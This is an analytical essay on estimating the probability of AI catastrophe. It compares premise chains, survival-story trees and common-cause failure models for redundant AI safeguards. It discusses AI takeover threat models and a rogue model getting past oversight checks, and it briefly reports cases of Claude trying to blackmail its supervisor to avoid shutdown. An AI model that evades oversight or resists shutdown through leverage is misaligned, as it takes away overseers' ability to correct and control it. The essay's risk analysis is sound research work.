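People who use this argument against AI sceptics may overlook a limit to it. A stage that comes true counts against a model only if a rival model gave that stage a higher probability. The superforecasters gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith to both feasibility and incentives, so these premises coming true is no reason to trust his later figures over theirs. The timing may be a reason, because the superforecasters, answering a separate question, gave only a 40% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2070, and its arrival in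 the next few years would count against their judgement. Sceptics who said that such systems were impossible have lost much more credibility than those who said that people would manage them.

### Soares's objections to Carlsmith

Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the institute, commented at length on Carlsmith's report, and Carlsmith replied to many of his points. Their exchange used a shorter version of the argument, with no separate premise about incentives and the last three premises combined into one.

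| Premise | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| APS systems become feasible by 2070 | 65% | 85% |
| Making them safe is much harder than making unsafe ones that look attractive | 35% | 95% |
| The unsafe ones disempower humanity, with catastrophic results | 20% | 95% |
| Product | 4.6% | 77% |

Soares's total is about 17 times Carlsmith's. Their estimates differ by a factor of 1.3 on dates, 2.7 on alignment difficulty and almost 5 on the final premise, so they disagree most about what happens after people deploy unsafe systems.

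Soares thought that for alignment to fail, the problem only had to be too hard to solve in the time between one team building a sufficiently capable system and somebody else releasing one. He didn't claim that it was harder than any problem humanity has faced, but he thought hoping to solve it in that time was like hoping that a new program will have no bugs. Carlsmith expected researchers to have years of practice on earlier systems that were similar enough to teach them something, and companies and armies to be slow to hand over important work to AI. He also gave some weight to the possibility that alignment turns out to be fairly easy.

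Carlsmith and Soares disagree about the final premise mostly because they disagree about warnings. Carlsmith expected serious but survivable failures to come first and to frighten people into acting. Soares thought that few systems would be able to do a trillion dollars of damage without also being able to kill everyone. If a warning did come, he expected people to fail to act on it, as he thought they were failing to act on COVID-19, which had not led to a worldwide ban on research that makes viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith found the COVID example fairly compelling, but he pointed to Chernobyl and Three Mile Island as counterexamples, since those nuclear accidents did far less harm and still caused a strong reaction. He could imagine an AI attack that killed 50 million people leading to research bans, and even to countries threatening to bomb one another's computing centres.

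Carlsmith conceded that he was thinking of revising his estimate for disempowerment, because AI is more likely to go on to take over in worlds where it does a trillion dollars of damage. He had made each estimate conditional on the earlier premises, but this suggested he might not have conditioned enough.

Soares also objected to the method, because someone who tries to sound reasonably uncertain will tend to put each step near 50%, which gives about 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, and Soares worried that it was largely a product of the number of steps. Carlsmith replied that some claims do have many parts, and that multiplying is right for a prediction such as that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you. The analyst needs to divide an argument into the parts it actually has, and if one fact affects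 several premises, such as how quickly AI improves, that fact should be a premise of its own.

Carlsmith's argument is stronger in principle, but it is harder to say whether his own numbers escaped the bias. His versions with three and six premises give almost the same total, but he deliberately made them consistent, so their agreement is not an independent check. Soares accidentally provided a more revealing check. His quick estimates for all six premises multiplied to 69%, compared with 77% for three. If the extra steps lowered his total even though he was watching for this effect, they may well have lowered other people's.

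The superforecasters' overall probability was 1%, but multiplying the group's figures for the six premises gives only 0.2%. The gap could be due to the multiple-stage fallacy or to the use of medians, which can produce a gap even when no forecaster reasons badly. For example, suppose three forecasters estimate the probabilities of two steps. Ann gives 0.9 and 0.2, Ben gives 0.2 and 0.9, and Cem gives 0.2 for both. The median for each step is 0.2, and multiplying the medians gives 4%. But Ann and Ben each give the whole chain an 18% chance and Cem gives it 4%, so the median of the three totals is 18%.

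Carlsmith also restated his argument as a list of reasons why humanity might be fine, to see whether the framing affected his numbers. Soares answered that any one piece of good luck in the restated list was still enough to save the world, so the list couldn't reveal a bias in favour of survival. Another reviewer, the forecaster Eli Lifland, wanted an account of what survival requires, as Soares did. He complained in *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that the report focused on how to avoid a catastrophe and not on how to reach a state in which one is extremely unlikely.

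### Robins's 2.76%

Robins (2025), in *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why*, started from the survival side. Liron Shapira, who hosts debates about AI risk, had listed 11 claims and argued that anyone who doesn't expect doom must accept at least one. Robins set aside two of them and gave the others probabilities:

| Reason for hope | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI that outperforms humans at all important mental tasks won't arrive by 2040 | 15% |
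| AI can't go far beyond human intelligence | 1% |
| AI won't be a physical threat | 1% |
| Intelligence leads to moral goodness | 30% |
| People will spot a rogue AI and stop it | 20% |
| The most powerful AI won't try to conquer the universe | 50% |
| Researchers can align a superintelligence | 20% |
| Once they have, people will enjoy peace | 80% |
| A hostile superintelligence will spare humanity | 1% |

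If doom required every hope except peace to fail, the probability would be about 18%. Robins used a flowchart instead and got 30.63%. A flowchart can give a higher probability because it can include several routes to doom, such as one in which researchers solve alignment and the future still goes badly.

Some of the hopes overlap. Intelligence might make an AI good, training might align it by default (which accounts for 40 of the 50 points for not conquering the universe), or researchers might align it with effort. If the first two fail because an AI's aims are very hard to shape, the third is also less likely. It isn't clear how far Robins's 20% allows for this, and if it doesn't, his baseline is too low.

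He then reduced the baseline for three pieces of outside evidence. Predictions of doom have always been wrong so far, superforecasters are not very worried, and neither are most AI developers and officials. He gave these Bayes factors of 0.75, 0.2 and 0.6 and multiplied:

0.3063 × 0.75 × 0.2 × 0.6 ≈ 2.76%

A Bayes factor is the probability of the evidence if a hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. It should multiply the odds of the hypothesis, but Robins multiplied the probability instead. His baseline corresponds to odds of 0.3063/0.6937, or about 0.44. Multiplying these odds by the three factors gives about 0.040, a probability of 3.8%. The mistake is small here, but someone who began at 90% would get 8% by Robins's arithmetic instead of the correct 45%.

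Combining the factors also assumes that they are independent evidence. Superforecasters know that past predictions of doom failed and that AI developers are pressing ahead, so their low estimates probably include both facts already. The superforecaster factor is by far the most important of the three, and its basis is weaker than Robins suggests. He relied on an average of 0.12% from *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)*, a study in which sceptics and people concerned about AI spent eight weeks reading and debating. As a commenter on his post noted, the organisers had sought sceptical forecasters. The superforecasters who judged Carlsmith's premises gave an estimate about eight times as high, for a deadline 30 years earlier.

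The outside evidence cut the baseline by a factor of 11, so the headline figure depends more on three quick adjustments than on the long discussion of reasons for hope. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, apparently Robins's sequel a year later, gives better odds of stopping a rogue AI, at 30%, but its total is six times as high, so something other than that step must have raised it.

### A tree with exclusive branches

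A team at AI Safety Camp, a research programme, tried a different structure in 2026. Herrington, in *We made a map of the doom debate*, presents an online tree that divides possible futures into groups that don't overlap. Users enter the probability of each group and the probability of catastrophe within it. With two groups, A and not-A, the total for a catastrophe E is

P(E) = P(A) × P(E|A) + P(not A) × P(E|not A)

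The tree first separates futures in which AI makes the catastrophe more likely from those in which it doesn't. It then divides the AI futures by whether most of the danger comes from one AI or several. It splits the single-AI futures by whether that AI has any internal model of the danger, which a simple missile-warning system would lack. If the AI has such a model, the last division is between expecting the catastrophe and causing it by mistake.

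This structure avoids the third of Yudkowsky's mistakes. Somebody who enters 50% everywhere gets a total of 50%, whether the tree has two branches or two hundred, while a chain of six steps at 50% gives 1.6%. Neither total is evidence about AI, since both result from how the structure combines the same middling answers. Because such answers pull this tree's total towards the middle, it will tend to overstate the probability of a catastrophe that is in fact very unlikely.

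The site also calculates how much each answer affects the total. If a user gives a 70% chance to the AI futures, a 20% chance of catastrophe in them and a 2% chance in the others, the total is 14.6%. Raising the 20% to 30% would add 7 points, while raising the 70% to 80% would add only 1.8. This user should therefore spend more time on how dangerous AI is in the AI futures than on how likely those futures are.

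Two people can compare answers in the same way. In Herrington's example, one person puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% if the danger comes from several AIs, and the other puts it at 15%. Adopting the other's figure would move the first person's total by 2.2 points and the second's by 2.4. Since the figure itself changes by 5 points, both must think it a little less than 50% likely that the danger comes from several AIs. They roughly agree on that probability, so they can focus on how dangerous that scenario would be.

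Several readers thought the tree was built around the wrong questions. One couldn't see why it mattered whether an AI has a model of the catastrophe, and wanted to know instead how fast AI will improve, whether current alignment techniques will keep working and whether governments will take the risk seriously. Herrington replied that a shared structure will always contain parts that some people find meaningless and others find essential. The exercise did help the team notice a danger they had hardly considered, that a powerful and otherwise well-aligned AI might make a mistake. But the critics have a point, because the tree still relies on the steps in Carlsmith's chain. To estimate how likely a catastrophe is if one AI expects to cause it, a user has to consider whether anyone would build such an AI, release it and fail to stop it, and then combine those judgments into a single number.

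### Checking a product

A reader who meets a new estimate of this kind can test it with a pencil. Carlsmith's original figures serve as the example.

- Take the nth root of the answer, where n is the number of steps. The sixth root of 5.1% is 61%, so the total is what anyone would get by giving about 61% to six questions on any subject. That is harmless if the separate figures vary for good reasons, and suspicious if they all lie close to the average.
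- Merge two neighbouring steps and estimate the result directly, or ask a friend who hasn't seen the list. Damage and disempowerment multiply to 26%. If the friend says 50%, one of the two estimates needs another look.
- Before judging a late step, write a few sentences explaining how all the earlier ones came to happen. An explanation such as "governments were too divided to act" will usually affect the next step too.
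- Add the cases in which the chain breaks and the catastrophe happens anyway. If those cases carry a 3% risk, the total rises from 5.1% to 5.1% + 94.9% × 3%, or about 8%.
- See how far each step could move the answer. Raising the catastrophe premise to certainty would lift the total only from 5.1% to 5.4%, but raising alignment difficulty to certainty would lift it to 12.8%. An hour spent on the evidence about alignment is worth more than an hour spent on whether disempowerment would be so bad.

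## Counting what survival requires

A forecaster can also start by asking what survival would require. Soares did so in a 2022 forum post, *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*. People kept asking him how he could be so sure of an outcome as narrow as catastrophe, and he answered that survival was the narrow outcome. He put the chance that misaligned AI ruins the world within our lifetimes above 90%.

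### Soares's requirements

Soares lists about 15 things that have to go right if artificial general intelligence (AGI) is to make the world better instead of destroying it. They fall into three groups:

- The world has to be in a suitable state. There must be some way of using an early AGI that prevents disaster, and a leading organisation must know of it and accept it. That organisation needs enough time to build an AGI, align it and use it, which probably means a lead of several years or rivals who all hold back. Governments must not get in the way.
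- Researchers have to solve alignment. They need a central part in how developers build AGI, they must notice every lethal problem early enough to solve it, and they must work on these problems productively. They also have to do much of this before there is an AGI to study, and either the work has to divide well among many people or they need a lot of time.
- The organisation that gets there first has to behave well. It must care about alignment in the right way, tell real solutions from fake ones under great pressure, and notice warning signs. Nobody may split off with the technology, leak it, or leak the ideas behind it.

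He gives no probabilities for the separate items, but they wouldn't have to be very low for his conclusion to hold. If humanity had an 85% chance of meeting each of 15 requirements, given that it had met the previous ones, it would have about a 9% chance of meeting them all.

Some of the items overlap, however. Leaks and departures are dangerous mainly because they shorten the leading organisation's head start, and Soares already lists having enough time as a requirement. Merging those three items with that requirement would leave 12, and at the same 85% each, the chance of survival would be 14%.

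Soares also admits that the factors "aren't totally disjunctive", because some requirements can stand in for others. A good enough technical solution might make careful organisations or worldwide coordination unnecessary. Suppose that the world, the research and the organisation each have an independent 40% chance of going right. If survival needs all three, its probability is 6.4%. But suppose that a quarter of the cases of successful research produce a method so reliable that the other two no longer matter. The probability of survival is then

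0.10 + 0.30 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 14.8%

The substitution more than doubles the chance of survival, but ruin is still 85% likely.

A commenter called titotal pointed out that ruin has a requirement too, since an unaligned AGI must also defeat humanity. Soares treats this as nearly certain without listing it as a premise. If the AGI had a 50% chance of winning, a 9% chance of meeting all the requirements for survival would imply a 46% chance of ruin instead of 91%. Rob Bensinger, who had helped edit the post, replied that human intelligence is easy to beat. He wrote that only a year passed between the first time an AI beat a professional Go player and the last time a professional beat the best AI. He called this a strong hint and not a proof, which seems fair, since a Go program doesn't have to obtain materials or avoid discovery.

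### Competence as a shared cause

The multiple-stage fallacy can also make survival seem too unlikely, if someone splits it into many stages and gives each too low a probability. Soares anticipated this objection. He agreed that his requirements are correlated, because a civilisation that can solve one of the problems is more likely to be able to solve the others, and that survival is therefore more likely than the product of their separate probabilities. But he has a low opinion of the competence they all depend on. His main evidence is the pandemic. By his account, the US government banned private COVID tests and confiscated protective equipment that states had bought.

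Suppose there is a 10% chance that humanity proves competent and has a 95% chance of meeting each of the 15 requirements. Otherwise it has a 50% chance at each. The probability of survival is

0.1 × 0.95¹⁵ + 0.9 × 0.5¹⁵ ≈ 4.6%

Someone who ignored the correlation would give each requirement its average probability of 54.5% and calculate a 0.01% chance of survival. Accounting for the correlation makes survival about 400 times as likely, but the chance of ruin is still above 95%, so Soares can accept the correlation and keep his conclusion.

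His conclusion then depends much less on the length of his list. Almost all of the 4.6% comes from the case in which humanity is competent, so doubling the chance of competence would nearly double the chance of survival. Soares says that his argument would collapse if humanity rapidly became much more competent about AGI than it seems to be about everything else. Competence may also vary more from task to task than he allows. For example, the government that mishandled testing also helped pay for vaccines that were ready within a year.

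### Four ways to survive

In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne also count what survival requires, but they list ways to survive, any one of which is enough. They consider the next few thousand years and define the destruction of humanity as extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, or the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. A world in which AI governs but leaves people largely free counts as survival.

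| Survival story | How humanity survives | Some of the difficulties |
|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | Scientific barriers keep AI from becoming powerful enough to destroy humanity | AI may help to improve AI, and millions of systems no cleverer than people could be dangerous if they ran the economy and the weapons |
| Cultural plateau | Humanity bans the research | Many people doubt the danger, developers are in a race, and the ban has to last |
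| Alignment | Powerful AI has no goal that leads it to destroy humanity | AI and people may compete for resources and control, and developers would replace an AI that ignored people with a more useful one |
| Oversight | People reliably detect and disable any AI with such a goal | Every check can fail, and old checks may not work on more powerful systems |

Some of these scenarios are much harder to achieve over such a long time. If oversight had a one in 1,000 chance of failing disastrously each year, independent of other years, it would have only a 5% chance of lasting 3,000 years. For a 50% chance, the average annual risk would have to be about one in 4,300.

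Humanity is destroyed only if all four stories fail, so Cappelen and colleagues apply the chain rule to the failures:

P(doom) = P(technical plateau fails) × P(cultural plateau fails | technical plateau fails) × P(alignment fails | both plateaus fail) × P(oversight fails | the other three fail)

The paper gives several sets of illustrative figures. The middle columns show each story's chance of success if the stories to its left have failed.

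| Judge | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Doom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 6.25% |
| Believer in alignment | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 21.6% |
| Believer in a ban | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 65.6% |

If survival instead needed all four successes, as it needs everything on Soares's list, the moderate optimist's figures would give a 93.75% chance of doom.

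The two structures can be combined, because each survival story has its own requirements. A ban requires decision-makers to believe that AI is extremely dangerous, conclude that the danger outweighs the benefits, and coordinate. If each of these had a 60% chance, a ban would have only a 22% chance. Most of the items on Soares's list are requirements for the alignment story if developers are in a hurry. He also allows that humanity might avoid the problem altogether, for example if scientists learn to emulate human brains before anyone builds an AGI. He says the probability of survival can't fall below the chance of such an escape, however many requirements he lists for alignment.

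### Why small disagreements grow

The optimist thinks each layer has a 10% chance of failing and the pessimist thinks 90%, so their estimates for each layer differ by a factor of nine. Over four layers, their estimates of doom differ by a factor of 9⁴ = 6,561. Cappelen and colleagues mistakenly write that the optimist thinks *survival* is 6,561 times as likely as the pessimist does. The optimist puts the chance of survival at 99.99% and the pessimist at 34%, a difference of only about a factor of three.

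A factor of nine is large. If one person gave each of the four layers a 40% chance of failing and another gave each 60%, their estimates of the chance that all four fail would be 2.6% and 13%, a fivefold difference. The factors compound fully only when one person is more hopeful about every layer. The believers in alignment and in a ban disagree about all four, but each is more hopeful about some, so their totals differ by a factor of only 2.2.

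Andrew Lohn's *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026) cites a study in which a group concerned about AI put the probability of an existential catastrophe at 0.25 and a group of sceptics put it at 0.001. With four layers, a fourfold disagreement about each layer's chance of failure is enough to produce this 250-fold gap. For example, the concerned group might think each layer 71% likely to fail, and the sceptics 18%.

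Cappelen and colleagues also consider a pessimist who gives each of the four stories between a 5% and a 25% chance of success. Both the preprint and the published version give the resulting probability of doom as roughly 24% to 81%. The upper figure is right, since 0.95⁴ is about 81%, but the lower figure should be about 32%, which is 0.75⁴. Since 0.75⁵ is about 24%, the calculation may have included one factor of 0.75 too many.

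Despite the wide range, they conclude that the risk is at least about 5%. Someone who gives the two plateaus an 80% chance of saving humanity must still accept a 20% chance of extremely powerful AI. To keep the probability of doom below 5%, that person must be more than 75% confident that alignment or oversight will then succeed. The calculation is correct, but whether such confidence is unreasonable depends on the evidence about alignment and oversight.

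Rory Svarc, in *Defending Alignment*, argues that this evidence is weak. Countries also have conflicting goals and seek power, but that alone is little reason to expect them to destroy humanity. Svarc adds that Cappelen and colleagues cite a list of alignment failures, half of which are older than the training method they are meant to discredit. In their December 2025 reply, Cappelen and colleagues argue that countries deter one another because they are comparably powerful, whereas people may be unable to deter a superintelligence. They also cite newer failures, including cases in which Anthropic's model Claude tried to blackmail its supervisor to avoid being shut down. Such cases make failure more plausible, but they don't establish whether the chance of success is 30% or 80%.

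### Dung's two bounds

The philosopher Leonard Dung, in *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*, praises the method but thinks it tends to overestimate the risk, because a list of survival stories may leave some out. His example is a world with many superhuman AIs, a lot of them misaligned, in which none can take over because the others would stop it. Neither a plateau nor alignment saves humanity there, and people aren't overseeing the AIs in any ordinary sense. Dung compares this with humanity today, where no single person has the power to destroy everyone and those who want to would struggle to organise a large enough group.

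He thinks adding a story called "anything else" doesn't solve the problem. It makes the list logically complete, but nobody can estimate the probability of scenarios they haven't thought of. Broadening "oversight" to include rival AIs doesn't help either if the person estimating its probability was thinking only of human inspectors.

An incomplete list of destruction stories, by contrast, underestimates the risk. Carlsmith's chain, for example, covers only AI that seeks power, so using it to estimate all AI risk would leave out terrorists with an AI-designed virus. Dung therefore treats the total from destruction stories as a lower bound on the risk and the total from survival stories as an upper bound. Together they give a range that should contain the true risk even if both lists are incomplete. If the lower bound is higher than the upper bound, at least one of the estimates must be wrong.

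Soares and Cappelen both list conditions for survival, but omitting an item from their lists causes errors in opposite directions. The direction depends on whether the missing item is an alternative or a requirement.

| What is on the list | Effect of an omission on the estimate of doom |
|---|---|
| Ways to survive, any one of which is enough | Too high |
| Things that survival requires, all of them | Too low |
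| Routes to doom, any one of which is enough | Too low |
| Steps in one route to doom, all of them required | Too high |

These bounds hold only if the probabilities of the listed items are right. Suppose a forecaster gives each of the four survival stories a 50% chance and reports 6.25% as an upper bound on the probability of doom. If each story actually has a 20% chance, and the forecaster missed a fifth with a 30% chance, the true probability is 0.8⁴ × 0.7, or about 29%. The omission raised the estimate, as Dung predicts, but overestimating the other four chances lowered it by far more. The lower bound can also fail if the forecaster overestimates the probability of a destruction story.

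Checking whether the bounds cross would catch some of these mistakes. Carlsmith's revised estimate of more than 10% is higher than the moderate optimist's 6.25%, so the first can't be a lower bound and the second an upper bound on the probability of the same event. But the two estimates don't concern quite the same event, because Carlsmith's catastrophe must happen by 2070 and requires people to lose power permanently, while Cappelen and colleagues allow thousands of years and don't count loss of political control alone. Anyone using Dung's check has to choose one definition and one deadline first. Even then, the range can be wrong when the bounds don't cross. Someone who underestimates every danger could get a range of 0.1% to 1% when the true figure is 20%.

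Cappelen and colleagues accept in principle that their method gives an upper bound, and are happy to add rival AIs as a fifth survival story. They doubt they have missed much else, and compare their method to estimating whether a friend will come to a party. You list the obvious reasons the friend might stay away, such as illness, a better party or a babysitter who cancels. You could forget one, but the estimate will be fairly reliable "assuming you've correctly estimated each individual risk".

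The comparison makes the method look better than it is, because people have seen many guests fail to turn up and know the usual reasons, but nobody has seen a civilisation survive superintelligence. In the fault-tree experiment on cars that won't start, even experienced mechanics gave too little weight to causes missing from the list.

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues that a survival story might come true without saving humanity. AI that stopped improving could still cause a slow, accumulative catastrophe like the one Kasirzadeh describes. If the first story has a 50% chance of coming true but would still leave a 10% risk of such a catastrophe, the moderate optimist's total rises from 6.25% to 11.25%. Cappelen and colleagues reply that AI able to cause extinction over hundreds of years is already too powerful to count as a technical plateau. This definition restores the upper bound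 only if forecasters allow for slow damage when they estimate the chance of a plateau.

### Unknown ways to survive

Marco Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, argues that the four even chances aren't as neutral as they look. People may well use aligned AI to oversee other AI, and they can't do that if alignment has failed. Grossi supposes that half of oversight's 50% chance depends on aligned AI. Once alignment has failed, oversight has only a 25% chance of success, and the probability of doom is

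0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75 ≈ 9.4%

This is a rise of 50% from 6.25%, though Grossi describes it as roughly 33%. If a third of oversight's chance depends on aligned AI and another third on a ban, the result is 10.4%.

The chain rule already allows for this, but Grossi argues that people may write down 50% without thinking about what the earlier failures would rule out. His own figures are no more reliable, since they depend on how he divides the methods of oversight. If he had listed ten equally likely methods, only one of which needed aligned AI, he would have calculated a 6.9% chance of doom.

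Grossi also objects to adding an "other" category. Giving it a 50% chance of saving humanity halves the moderate optimist's probability of doom to about 3.1%. But if the category contained four separate survival stories, each with a 50% chance, the probability would be 0.39%. He sees no sensible basis for choosing between such numbers, and concludes that we can state the probability of doom only by assuming something about the unknown stories. *Dark Speculation* (2025) similarly argues, about advanced AI in general, that we can't assign probabilities to events unless somebody can say what the events are.

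This objection weakens a precise estimate more than an upper bound, because unknown ways to survive can only lower the 6.25% if the figures for the four known stories are right. Lowering it to 0.39% requires 94% confidence that something nobody has named will save humanity if all four fail, which few optimists would want to defend.

Grossi's last objection is that trying one survival story and failing can damage the others. If an accident frightened governments into restricting AI research and funding for the field disappeared, a powerful AI might still appear, mostly by improving itself. The methods for controlling it would then be out of date. The AI might also learn that people had tried to prevent its existence and regard them as a threat. "The ban fails" can therefore mean either that nobody tried to impose a ban or that people tried and failed, and oversight may have a much better chance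 in the first case.

Cappelen and colleagues describe a conflict in the other direction, in which a working safeguard makes a ban on further AI development less likely. In their example, a safety system stops an AI from destroying a city in 2030, so nobody is alarmed enough to impose one. Ten years later, a more powerful AI gets past the system and destroys humanity.

They have published replies to critics, but none to Grossi. The party comparison is a partial answer to him, since they think unknown survival stories are unlikely to matter much. But it doesn't cover how one attempt at survival could spoil another.

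Lohn offers a way to report what a forecaster doesn't know without inventing a figure for "other". If you have seen only three faces of a die, one with a star and two blank, the evidence for a star covers one face in six and the evidence against it covers two. Lohn calls the first share, 1/6, the Belief in a star. The Plausibility of a star is the share that the contrary evidence doesn't exclude, 4/6. The gap between them comes from the three faces you haven't seen. These two numbers resemble Dung's bounds, but Lohn warns that they don't always bound the probability, particularly when they come from combining the opinions of experts who contradict one another.

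He suggests asking experts for three numbers that add up to one: how certain they are of catastrophe, how certain they are that there will be none, and how much they don't know. An expert who answers 0.25, 0.75 and 0 has strong evidence that catastrophe is unlikely. One who answers 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996 knows almost nothing. Both might reasonably give 25% if asked for a single probability, because a quarter of each expert's evidence points to catastrophe.

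## Testing whether failures are independent

The commuter who relied on a car, a train and a bus was stuck at home far more often than you would expect from their separate failure rates, because frost tended to stop all three. Safeguards can share causes of failure in the same way. Reactor engineers have a standard correction for this dependence. Software researchers have measured it by having many people each write a program for the same task and counting how often the programs failed together.

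### Common-cause failures in reactors

Many nuclear reactors have an auxiliary feedwater system, which keeps water flowing to the steam generators if the main supply stops. It has several pumps so that losing one has little effect. But a technician who misreads the manual may set every pump wrongly, in which case the spares don't help.

NUREG/CR-5485, a set of guidelines from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), defines a common-cause failure as two or more components failing at the same time, or within a short interval, as a direct result of a shared cause. Under the guidelines, analysts first sort the components into groups with a high potential for failing together. According to a later NRC report, the members of a group are usually alike in purpose, manufacturer, maintenance or environment.

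For each group, the analysts then look for root causes and coupling factors. A root cause is the reason a component fails, such as a mistake in the maintenance manual. A coupling factor is whatever exposes several components to that cause, such as one crew using the manual on every pump. Plant operators can prevent the joint failure by correcting the manual or by assigning the pumps to different crews. Using different crews also helps protect against mistakes that nobody has found yet.

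Next, the analysts add the shared cause to the fault tree. If three pumps can each fail for a reason of their own (A, B or C) or because of a shared cause (S), the system fails if

(A OR S) AND (B OR S) AND (C OR S)

Multiplying out the brackets and removing the unnecessary steps leaves two minimal cut sets, {A, B, C} and {S}. The computer whose two processors drew on one power supply had the same structure. Engineers can see a power supply on the drawing, but S also includes shared causes that nobody has listed separately, so the analysts estimate the probability of S from records of how often similar components have failed together.

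A shared cause can account for most system failures even when it is rare. Suppose, with invented figures, that each of three pumps fails to start one time in 100, and that one in 20 of those failures has a cause that disables all three. The probability of a shared failure is then 0.0005. The probability of three separate failures is 0.0095³, which is less than one in a million, so shared causes account for more than 99% of the cases in which all three pumps fail.

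Inspectors at real plants also look for such causes. When they find a deficiency that could have affected all the redundant parts of a system, the NRC adjusts the probability of a common-cause failure. The agency says this increased potential for joint failure is often a substantial part of the risk from a deficiency.

### The beta factor

The simplest way to put a number on S is the beta-factor model. Beta (β) is the share of a component's failures that come from causes affecting the whole group. If each of n components fails with a probability of Q, a shared cause disables all of them with a probability of βQ, and each fails for its own reasons with a probability of (1 − β)Q. When these probabilities are small,

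P(all n fail) ≈ βQ + [(1 − β)Q]ⁿ

For three safety checks that each fail 10% of the time, with a beta of 0.1, this gives

0.1 × 0.1 + 0.09³ = 0.01 + 0.0007 ≈ 0.0107

If the three checks failed independently, the probability of all three failing would be 0.001. A shared cause behind a tenth of each check's failures makes the triple failure about 11 times as likely. The chain rule gives the same answer. The first check fails 10% of the time. Given that failure, the second fails 18% of the time, and given both, the third fails 59% of the time, because two failures are more likely to come from the shared cause than from coincidence.

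In the invented example of the rogue model and the thief, an AI model with a harmful aim had to get past three checks. If each check alone has a 0.1 probability of failing and beta is 0.1, the probability of the rogue-model route rises from 0.0001 to 0.1 × 0.0107, or 0.00107. The probability of the theft route stays at 0.001, so the total rises from 0.0011 to about 0.0021. The rogue model's share of the risk rises from about 9% to slightly more than half.

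The correction also changes how much another check helps. If the checks are independent, adding a fourth cuts the probability that they all fail from 0.001 to 0.0001. With a beta of 0.1, the probability falls only from 0.0107 to 0.0101, because adding similar checks can't reduce the 0.01 that comes from the shared cause. Halving beta instead, perhaps by giving one of the three checks to a team with different methods, would cut the probability to 0.0059.

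The model's main simplification is that a shared cause disables every component in the group. Reactor analysts now mostly use two refinements of the model. The Multiple Greek Letter model adds parameters for how far a shared failure spreads, such as the probability that a failure shared by two components also reaches a third. If that probability were 0.5 for the three checks, the probability that all three fail would be about 0.0064 instead of 0.0107. The alpha-factor model uses failure records to estimate the share of failure events that involve exactly one component, exactly two, and so on. *Review of the Causal Alpha Factor Method* (Wishart, Kiper and Beckton, 2026) discusses a newer version that also accounts for the cause of each failure.

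The NRC report on grouping warns that uncertainty about common-cause failures can also lead analysts to overestimate the potential for them, enough to affect decisions. Reactor analysts have decades of records on pumps and valves, but nobody has comparable records for the safeguards on advanced AI, so the beta of 0.1 is only an illustration. A beta of 0.02 would put the triple failure at about 0.003, still nearly three times the figure for independent checks, and a beta of 0.5 would put it at about 0.05.

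### Failures that share a hidden condition

Safeguards can also be dependent when no single event disables them all. Suppose AI companies and their regulators are either careful or careless, and a forecaster thinks the two are equally likely. Each safeguard fails 1% of the time if they are careful and 19% of the time if they are careless. In either case, the safeguards fail independently, because the teams running them never meet and one team's mistake doesn't affect another's.

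Each check still fails 10% of the time on average, but the probability that all three fail is

0.5 × 0.01³ + 0.5 × 0.19³ ≈ 0.0034

This is more than three times the 0.001 calculated from the average failure rate. The first failure raises the probability that the forecaster is in a careless world from 50% to 95%. That raises the probability that the second check fails from 10% to 18%, even though the first failure doesn't cause the second.

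The beta-factor model also gave an 18% probability for the second failure. The two kinds of dependence give the same results for pairs of checks but different results for larger groups. The table gives the expected number of failures in 1,000 cases.

| | Independent checks | Hidden condition | Shared cause, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One particular check fails | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Two particular checks both fail | 10 | 18 | 18 |
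| All three fail | 1 | 3.4 | 10.7 |
| All four fail, if there is a fourth | 0.1 | 0.7 | 10.1 |

A fourth check is useful if the problem is general carelessness, because even careless people catch most mistakes, but it adds almost no protection against a cause that disables every check at once.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked out the general theory for computer programs. They considered systems that run several separately written programs and accept the majority's answer. Some inputs are harder to handle than others, so let θ be the share of programmers whose program would fail on a given input. Two programs chosen at random both fail on that input with a probability of θ². Averaging over all inputs gives

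P(both fail) = p² + σ²

where p is the average of θ and σ² is its variance, a measure of how much the difficulty differs between inputs. The programs fail independently only if the variance is zero, which means that every input is equally hard. In the example of the careful and careless worlds, the failure rate of a check takes the place of θ, and the formula gives 0.1² + 0.09² = 0.0181, or the 18 in 1,000 in the table.

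Low failure rates don't imply independence. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's illustrations, programs fail on one input in 5,000 on average, and no input makes more than a tenth of the programs fail. If failures were independent, a majority vote among five programs would bring the failure rate below one in a billion. Because some inputs are harder than others, it takes 17 programs.

Voting can even increase the chance of failure. If 60% of programmers would write a program that fails on a certain input, a single program has a 60% chance of failing on it, but a majority vote of three has about a 65% chance. A panel of AI safety reviewers that decides by majority vote would likewise do worse than a single reviewer on a danger that most reviewers overlook.

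Hidden conditions also make independence hard to test. If researchers run all their tests at companies in a careful world, they will find that the checks rarely fail and that the failures are independent. Those findings would be correct there but would not show how the checks perform in a careless world. Researchers need cases from a range of conditions, including bad ones, to detect the dependence.

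### Twenty-seven programs for the same task

Eckhardt and Lee had little data on how much the difficulty of real inputs varies. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reported an experiment in which 27 students each wrote their own version of the same program. Engineers already relied on separately written programs so that one could catch errors in another. The Airbus A310 used a pair to control its flaps and slats, and the Swedish railways used a pair for signals around Gothenburg.

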